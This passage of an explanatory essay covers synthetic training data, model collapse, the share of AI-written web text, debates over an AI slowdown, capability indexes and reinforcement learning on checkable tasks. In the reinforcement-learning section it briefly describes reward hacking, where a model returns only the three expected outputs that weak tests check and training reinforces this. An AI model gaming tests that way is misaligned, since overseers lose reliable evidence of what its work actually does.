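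Even when the error is bounded, in this model it can end up 64% higher than with human data alone. In a test with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The language test is also a little odd, because it used TinyStories in place of human text, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories. But the main result has held up fairly well. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that numerous studies have found bounded error when developers keep the original data.

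The real web is much closer to accumulation than to replacement, because existing text remains available after a model is trained, and the leading companies have kept copies of the web from before ChatGPT. Still, old pages do disappear, and developers train on a selection of what remains. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2024 study, say that error seems to stabilise in tests with such a selection, but that nobody had proved it must. They expect some rare material to be lost, but no catastrophic decline.

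Training on generated text may do the most harm in languages with few speakers. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that generated text can easily overwhelm a small body of human writing, and that automatic filters may remove genuine but unusual language while keeping the generated text.

### Does a small share of synthetic text do harm?

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a regression setting, larger training sets can stop improving the model even when only 1% of the data is synthetic.

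An example with averages shows how a small share of synthetic data can matter. Suppose the true average of some quantity is 100, but synthetic examples average 110. If they make up 1% of the data, the estimated average settles at 100.1 as the dataset grows. Random noise hides this error in a small dataset, but adding more of the same mixture reduces only the noise.

This is a limit on improvement rather than a decline over generations, and it may be too high to matter much in practice. The argument also assumes that the synthetic data are wrong in a consistent way. Training on a mixture can work better than training on human text alone if developers filter out the worst examples, or if the generated text teaches something useful that the human text presents badly.

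Theorists have also tried to calculate how much new human text would guarantee stability. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, model a dataset that grows as both people and models add to it. A model set to a low temperature produces common outcomes even more often than they appear in its training data, and new human data counteracts this.

An earlier analysis used straight-line distance to measure the gap between a model and human text. This works badly when there are many possible outcomes. If two sources each spread their output evenly over a different half of 100,000 outcomes, they have nothing in common, yet the distance between them is only about 0.006. Marchi and colleagues use a measure that stays large in this case, and conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than the earlier analysis implied.

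Their formula requires more than 2 million human examples for every synthetic one if the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a thousand and the model samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. No developer could meet that requirement. But the theorem gives an amount of human data that is enough to prevent collapse, and it doesn't show that a model trained on less would collapse. The safe proportion for a real language model remains unknown.

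### How much of the web do models write?

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of English web pages in July 2026. The researchers took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives, going back to January 2021, and ran the text through a detector called Open Pangram, which scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). They counted any page that scored at least 0.2.

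Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%. However, only 10–15% of pages have a publication date, and they may not be typical of the rest.

The detector makes mistakes in both directions. It flagged about 1% of pages in archives from before ChatGPT, which Pew Research Center attributes largely to false alarms. As a check, the researchers ran 62,370 pages through the same company's commercial detector, and the two agreed in 96% of cases. Most of that agreement is to be expected, because both detectors classify nearly every page as human-written. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

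Pew's account gives no figure for how many AI-written pages the detector misses. If it catches a fraction $s$ of them and wrongly flags 1% of human pages, the true share $p$ satisfies

$$0.10 = s\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)$$

A detector that misses nothing implies a true share of 9%. If it misses half of the AI-written pages, the true share is 18%.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tried to correct for both kinds of error. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages, used a second detector for the English ones, and estimated the error rates from labelled texts and from pages archived before 2022. They estimated the AI-generated share at 24% in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

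The gap between 10% and 24% is wide for two studies that used the same detector and archive. By the formula above, missed pages could explain it only if the detector overlooked about three in five AI pages. The studies also selected their pages differently. For instance, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text. The choice of languages doesn't help explain the gap, because they found more AI text in English than in other languages. It seems safest to say that models write or edit between a tenth and a quarter of web pages.

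These pages are more common on less central sites. The corrected share was 11.6% on the most central sites, measured by how many other well-linked sites link to them, and 27.5% on the least central. Of six groups of sites ranked by centrality, the two least central accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth. In Pew's uncorrected figures for 2026, about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov sites showed signs of AI, barely more than the detector's false-alarm rate. A developer who favours well-linked or institutional sites will therefore collect less AI text than the overall figures suggest.

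The effect on forecasts of when text will run out is small. If a developer had to discard 24% of the stock, and datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year as in the 2024 forecast, text would run out about four months earlier.

### Rewriting human text

In the collapse experiments, models wrote freely or continued a short passage. Most successful uses of synthetic text instead give the model a complete human document to work from. If the document mentions a rare bird, a good rewrite will mention it too, even if the bird seldom appears elsewhere.

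In the simplest version, a model rewords an existing page. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about California's electricity supply in 2019. The rewrite changes the wording and order but keeps the state, year, amount of power and share from solar. A model can also turn a page into a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers.

At first, developers put more effort into having models write textbooks from scratch than into having them rewrite web text. For its Phi-1 model of 2023, Microsoft used about 1 billion tokens of model-written textbooks and exercises, along with about 6 billion tokens of filtered web data. About 40% of the training data for its Phi-4 model of 2024 was synthetic. Tramel, who works on synthetic data at NVIDIA, says this approach is hard to extend to trillions of tokens, because somebody has to list everything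 a model should know, and the list misses things that users take for granted. The web already covers these subjects, so rewriting it avoids the problem. Developers use NVIDIA's chips to generate synthetic data, so Tramel's enthusiasm deserves some caution.

Models can also write exercises. To make some of the training data for Phi-4, Microsoft started with existing computer code, had a model write a problem that the code would solve, and kept the pairs that matched. NVIDIA had a model write a science question inspired by a passage, then answer it without seeing the passage, so that it had to reason instead of copying.

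Code can also be checked by a computer. If a model translates a Python program into C++, a developer can run both versions and discard the translation if the results differ. This keeps many errors out of the next model's training data. The collapse experiments did not try to filter out errors. Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of check to reward correct answers.

### Do the rewrites make better models?

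The most informative public comparison is probably *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets. The team trained identical 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and compared their average scores on 12 sets of questions. The best dataset of ordinary web pages gave a score of 13.77.

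| Form of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original pages |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mixing original web pages into the synthetic text helped in every case, although the difference for maths problems was too small to mean much. Every mixture from 10% to 90% synthetic text gave better results than the web pages alone, and 60–80% worked best.

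The original pages mainly restored performance on tests of common sense and everyday language. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the mixture with tables still scored only 7.66, compared with 9.25 for web pages. The largest gains were in reading comprehension and factual knowledge. Part of these gains may come from the format, since text arranged as questions and answers resembles the tests. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking this effect for better data in general.

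Variety in the generated text mattered more than neatness. The generator Qwen 3 always produced a problem and a solution, but in a larger sample more than three-quarters of its outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, yet models trained on its text did better. Using a larger generator rarely helped, and for the maths problems one with 1 billion parameters gave slightly better results than one with 27 billion.

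Rewriting can also make usable the pages that a developer would otherwise discard. A model trained only on pages rated high for educational value scored 11.82. When rewritten versions of the lowest-rated pages replaced half of those pages, the score rose to 12.99. The 2024 forecast assumed that developers would keep only 10–40% of web text, so rewriting could add a lot of usable text if this works for large models.

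A larger set of experiments from 2025, by Kang and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. According to Tramel's summary, they trained more than 1,000 models and found that purely synthetic text did no better than ordinary web text, but a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web pages reached the same performance five to ten times faster. Rewritten text did no visible harm, but textbooks written from scratch did when they made up a large share of the training text.

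Some of the largest reported gains come from DatologyAI, which sells training-data preparation and so has a commercial interest in the results. *BeyondWeb* (2025) presents the company's synthetic dataset. Models trained with it beat those trained with NVIDIA's synthetic data by 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points at 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens from RedPajama, an older public dataset.

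Developers also have to pay for writing the text, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a generator with 3 billion parameters writes all 23.2 billion tokens, the total compute is

$$\underbrace{6 \times 8 \times 10^{9} \times 23.2 \times 10^{9}}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{2 \times 3 \times 10^{9} \times 23.2 \times 10^{9}}_{\text{writing}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

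This is about 14% of the compute for the RedPajama run. A comparison with a newer, better-filtered dataset would probably show a smaller saving.

Developers of recent open models use very different amounts of synthetic text, from nearly half of the training tokens for Trinity Large to none in the pre-training of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. Of the 6.3 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset, 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Kimi K2's developers found that training once on each of ten different rewrites of a text worked at least as well as training ten times on a single rewrite. Developers can still build a large model without synthetic pre-training text, as Microsoft did, but it is unclear whether adding some would have made Microsoft's model better.

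Mixing synthetic and human text has fairly consistently worked better than using synthetic text alone, but the best proportion depends on the kind of rewriting and the quality of the web pages. The controlled studies are also small. Niklaus and colleagues tested models with up to 6.2 billion parameters but used only 21 billion tokens, less than a 700th of Llama 3's dataset.

### What rewriting cannot add

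Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three things a developer may lack: more data of a familiar kind, better examples of a familiar skill, and examples of knowledge or skills the dataset doesn't contain. Rewriting existing text helps with the first two. It can also help a model remember rare facts, because a fact that appears once on the web can be restated in a timeline, a quiz and a summary.

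Text written by models does little for the third. The web may contain thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but hardly any record of how an analyst built one. A language model can invent the missing steps, but the finished spreadsheet doesn't show whether an experienced analyst would have worked that way. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial spreadsheets as training examples.

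A model rewriting a page can add knowledge that the page lacks, but it learned most of that knowledge from other human text, and what it adds may be wrong. Checking the model's output partly solves this problem. A program that passes its tests can be new and useful even if no human has written anything like it. The method works only as well as the check, and Forethought says developers have much less data for good research judgement than for programming.

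## Did AI progress slow down?

Late in 2024, several news reports suggested that bigger training runs were no longer producing large improvements. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, which covers a week of these reports, says OpenAI insiders told reporters that Orion, the planned successor to GPT-4, did not reliably outperform it. *Has AI scaling hit a limit?*, from the investment firm Foundation Capital, says Orion matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training, but the rest of the run added much less than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had, and its coding showed no consistent improvement. Google's newest Gemini was reportedly below the company's own expectations, and Anthropic had delayed its next Claude model. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, the companies responded by moving effort from pre-training to fine-tuning and to multi-step reasoning when the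 model is used.

The Orion comparison is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it sounds. If the model matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training, the rest of the run multiplied its compute by five. GPT-4 had used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Scaling laws relate performance to ratios of compute, and on a logarithmic scale a fivefold increase is less than two-fifths of a seventyfold one, so the gain should have been much smaller. That doesn't explain the lack of progress in coding, though, and outsiders couldn't check what anonymous employees said about an unreleased model.

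*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) named the suspected limit the "pretraining frontier", the most that developers can achieve by scaling up pretraining alone with the resources they have.

Two OpenAI releases in 2025 seemed to confirm that developers had reached a limit. Many people found GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February, disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, which would have been "a big disaster" for the company. GPT-5, released in August, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which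 it labels speculative, is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about three times GPT-4's compute.

The most authoritative case for a slowdown came in November 2026 from AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve takeaways. The first is that scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints". *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) explains that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

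The panel describes the limits of one method, and it thinks developers have already begun to move to others. In its twelfth takeaway, it calls the pace of AI progress over the past five years unprecedented and warns that the next five will be just as surprising if that pace continues. The headline alone might give readers the impression that the panel thinks AI has stalled.

### Why GPT-5 was not a hundred times larger

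A shortage of text may explain GPT-5's modest size, but a shortage of chips explains it at least as well. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, at the start of 2025. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed chips to answer users' questions and run experiments, so in You's view, tying up that many would have been "pretty irresponsible".

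Companies also can't keep multiplying compute by 100 as often as they once did. Doing so every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year. Doing so every three years requires nearly fivefold annual growth, which You thought might be feasible.

In 2024 developers also began to release reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Training an existing model to reason well cost far less than pre-training a giant one, so developers had a cheaper use for their chips. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pre-training "isn't dead" and would pick up again once these easier gains shrank. You's forecast put the next attempt at a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP in 2027.

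The best evidence against this account is Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5, but Transformer reported that evaluators did not find it markedly better. Some people suspected that xAI had skipped the algorithmic improvements its rivals were making. If so, Grok 4 shows that compute alone now improves models less, relative to good methods, than it used to, which is disappointing for anyone who expected scale to be enough.

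### The record on one scale

It is hard to compare GPT-4 with a model of 2026 directly, because tests that were difficult in 2023 are now too easy and tests that are difficult now would have given GPT-4 almost nothing. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many tests. Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each test from the models that have taken it, and estimates each model's capability from its scores. In simplified form, a model with capability $C$ should get a score of

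$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-d)}}$$

on a test with difficulty $d$. The constant $a$ controls how quickly the score rises as models improve. On an imaginary test with $d = 140$ and $a = 0.2$, GPT-4 would score about 6%, GPT-5 88% and Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, 99%. The test separates the first two models well, but it would hardly distinguish Claude Fable 5 from a better model. The index can still rank them if they have taken harder tests.

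Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

A second measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests how well models work on their own. It times human experts on software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The table combines Epoch AI's index scores with METR's results, as given in Epoch's late 2025 study *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

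| Model | Released | Index | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 6 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | no figure |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
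| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | no figure |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | no figure |

The top score on the index rose by 36 points in the little over three years from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, but it hardly changed in the first year. GPT-4 led for about a year, longer than any model since, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. People who said in 2023 that progress had stalled were therefore right about the best public models of the next several months. This was because GPT-4's rivals were well behind and needed about a year to catch up, not because GPT-4 had got worse or text had run out. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

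The index also covers the two GPT-4 snapshots that Chen and colleagues compared. The June 2023 version scores 121.9, about 4 points below the March version. The 90% ranges overlap, so it's unclear whether the update made GPT-4 less capable. Even if the whole difference is real, it is small by later standards, because the leading models have gained that much about every four months since September 2024.

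GPT-4.5 also did better on this scale than its reputation suggests. It scored 11 points above GPT-4 and was the strongest model yet that did not use long reasoning. But it came out two months after o1, a reasoning model that scored 5 points higher.

### Progress sped up before the slowdown reports

To test whether the pace had changed, Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set new records between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024, with scores rising about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the measured acceleration probably began before the slowdown reports appeared.

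The evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming, since there are only 17 data points. When the researchers resampled the data, two lines fit better than one in 80–90% of cases, depending on how heavily they penalised the extra complexity. They did not test a smooth curve, which might fit as well without a sudden change in April 2024.

METR's measure points in the same direction. Task length grew from 5 minutes with GPT-4 to nearly 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every five to six months. The Opus 4.5 estimate is very uncertain, with a range from under 2 hours to about 20. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of task length. If that still held, Claude Fable 5's 36-point lead over GPT-4 would correspond to about seven doublings, or tasks of around 14 hours, though this is an extrapolation. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities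 Index (ECI)*, the index did not use METR's tests as inputs at launch, so shared test data does not explain the agreement between the two measures.

Both measures probably overstate the models' abilities somewhat. Developers can train with particular tests in mind, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this would make some models look more capable than they are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also describes growing doubts about the reliability of tests, but concludes that models improved rapidly in 2025.

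The top score rose by less than a point between late April and early August 2026, when the earlier trend would have added about 4. A sceptic could also cite this as evidence of a slowdown, but each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the shortfall could easily be noise. The tests may also have become too easy. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That leaves little room for the next model to show an improvement.

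Unsolved problems do not have this weakness. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians first proved the three-dimensional case in 2025.

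On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that answers the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. As the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Claude built a counterexample, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Three and a half years earlier, the dispute about GPT-4 was about whether it could recognise a prime number below 20,000.

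### Learning from tasks instead of text

Much of the improvement since 2024 came from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. One common version works like this:

1. The developer gives the model a task and has a program ready to check the result. The task might be a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a coding job with a set of tests.
2. The model makes several attempts, perhaps 16, and writes out its reasoning each time. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.
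3. The checking program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training procedure subtracts the average reward for that task. If four attempts out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets $+0.75$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25$.
5. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the attempts with positive values more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. The updated model then moves on to new tasks.

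Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. If one attempt succeeds because the model checked its arithmetic, training makes that kind of checking more common. Over many tasks, the model learns to write longer and more careful reasoning without being prompted to think step by step.

The tasks have to be of the right difficulty. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, subtracting the average leaves every value at zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For a model that solves a task with probability $p$, the chance of getting a useful mixture is

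$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

If a model makes 16 independent attempts at a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99% when its success rate is one in four, but only 15% when the rate is one in a hundred, and less than 2% when it is one in a thousand. So reinforcement learning still depends on pre-training to produce a model that sometimes gets the answer right by itself. As the model improves, the developer has to keep finding harder tasks.

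Reinforcement learning needs very little human text, because people supply only the problems and a way to check the answers. A million problems of 100 tokens each come to 100 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of Llama 3's dataset. If the model attempts each problem 16 times and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 160 billion tokens, and every attempt receives a reward.

Some training tasks are easy to produce because checking an answer is easier than finding it. A program can multiply 47 by 53, ask a model to factor 2,491 and check the answer by multiplying. Other tasks take a lot of work to produce. A developer who wants a model to rebuild a complicated piece of software needs the original software, a safe place to run the new version and tests thorough enough to catch mistakes. If the tests try only three inputs, a model can earn the full reward by writing a program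 that only returns the three expected outputs, and training will reinforce that behavior.

DeepSeek's models are a rare public example of how much this can add. The company built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so R1 needed no additional pre-training text. V3 scored 133.1 on the index in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 a month later. That gain of 6.6 points is larger than the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for successive record-holders among models without long reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training for R1 took less than a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model. METR's task length rose less impressively, from 18 to 27 minutes.

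The gain from longer reasoning also comes at a price each time someone uses the model. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 20 times as much computation as one with 500 tokens. In return, the model can break a problem into steps, notice a mistake and try another approach. When a program can check the result, the model can also make many separate attempts. If it succeeds 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success:

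$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Pre-training kept improving as well. The best score among models without long reasoning barely moved in the year after GPT-4, but rose by 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025. Some of this gain must have come from better fine-tuning, and some from better selection of training text, which had cut the compute needed in small experiments by a factor of 12. The index can't separate these causes, but if pre-training had reached its limit in late 2024, the year to February 2025 should not have brought its largest gain.

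These gains also have limits. In 2025, Epoch AI's researchers thought developers could not keep increasing compute for reinforcement learning at the then-current rate for much more than a year, because spending on it had started small and was approaching the cost of pre-training.

### Did scarce text slow progress anyway?

The shortage of text could have slowed AI progress even if the overall pace held steady or rose. Forethought argued in September 2026 that AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality text on the internet, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. It also thinks that limits on the amount and quality of data are already "somewhat" reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs.

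The argument is plausible, because better text would presumably have given developers a better base model on which to use reinforcement learning. But Forethought offers the claim as an analogy in an argument about future AI research, and does not measure the size of the effect.

The effect of scarce text on AI progress would be difficult to measure, because nobody can observe a version of 2025 with a larger internet. Researchers can't isolate it by subtracting the contribution of reinforcement learning, since developers turned to reinforcement learning partly because pre-training was giving less. With plenty of new text, they might have spent less on it. A shortage of chips, like a shortage of text, would also have led to fewer giant models and more interest in cheaper methods. The companies that could tell these causes apart do not publish their results.

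The Chinchilla rule gives a rough check on the claim that a shortage of text slowed progress. For GPT-5's estimated compute, the optimal amount of text is about 15 trillion tokens, no more than Meta had used for Llama 3 in April 2024. If OpenAI overtrained GPT-5 tenfold, meaning it used ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 47 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the largest text dataset any developer has disclosed. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would need about 58 trillion tokens without overtraining and 130 trillion with fivefold overtraining, but by You's account OpenAI could not spare the chips for such a run in 2025.

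The quantity of text was therefore probably not the main constraint that year, at least for OpenAI. A shortage of good text on particular subjects is more likely to have been the constraint, and Forethought emphasises this version of the claim. Researchers could test part of it by pre-training two models with equal compute, one on a richer collection of text, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. If the difference in performance shrank or vanished after reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning would be a substitute for good text. If the difference grew, the shortage would be limiting models more than their final scores suggest. A small experiment might not settle the question for the largest models, and a full-size one would cost as much as training two leading models.

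### Faster where a computer can check the answer

If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks drove much of the recent progress, models should have improved most on those tasks. Most of the available measures also use checkable tasks, because the easiest way to score a benchmark is to have a program compare each answer with a known solution. This makes it hard to tell whether models improved as much on other tasks.

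In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with verifiable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly rather than stall, but they think people and organisations will take much longer to change how they work.

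Epoch AI's own trial, published a week later in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, supports them on how well models currently do open-ended work. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings.

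OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure. An employer who compared them only on that index would not know that Claude Fable 5.2 was much better at this kind of work.

The models preferred their own output to better work by humans, which suggests why the problem may be hard to train away. When no program can check a task, a developer can use another model as the judge, but a judge with this preference would reward the faults that training is supposed to remove. Human experts judge research reports better, but they are slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs a very large number of judgements.

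Checkability doesn't explain all of the unevenness. Stanford HAI's 2026 survey found that models could win gold at the mathematical olympiad but read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Clock readings are easy to check, and developers could generate as many pictures of clocks as they wanted. Developers can use checkable tasks to improve a model, but they still have to decide which tasks are worth training on.

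Some open-ended work also has a result that a computer can measure. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding program carried them out. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. Choosing a good experiment takes judgement, but these tasks have a numerical result that shows whether the choice was good, while Epoch AI's reports do not.

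Epoch AI's trial also measures the level models have reached, not how fast they are improving. Nobody gave the same tasks to GPT-4 in 2023, and it would probably have done much worse. The gap between the two kinds of work can widen even while models improve at both, so the trial is evidence that progress has been uneven, but not that it has slowed.
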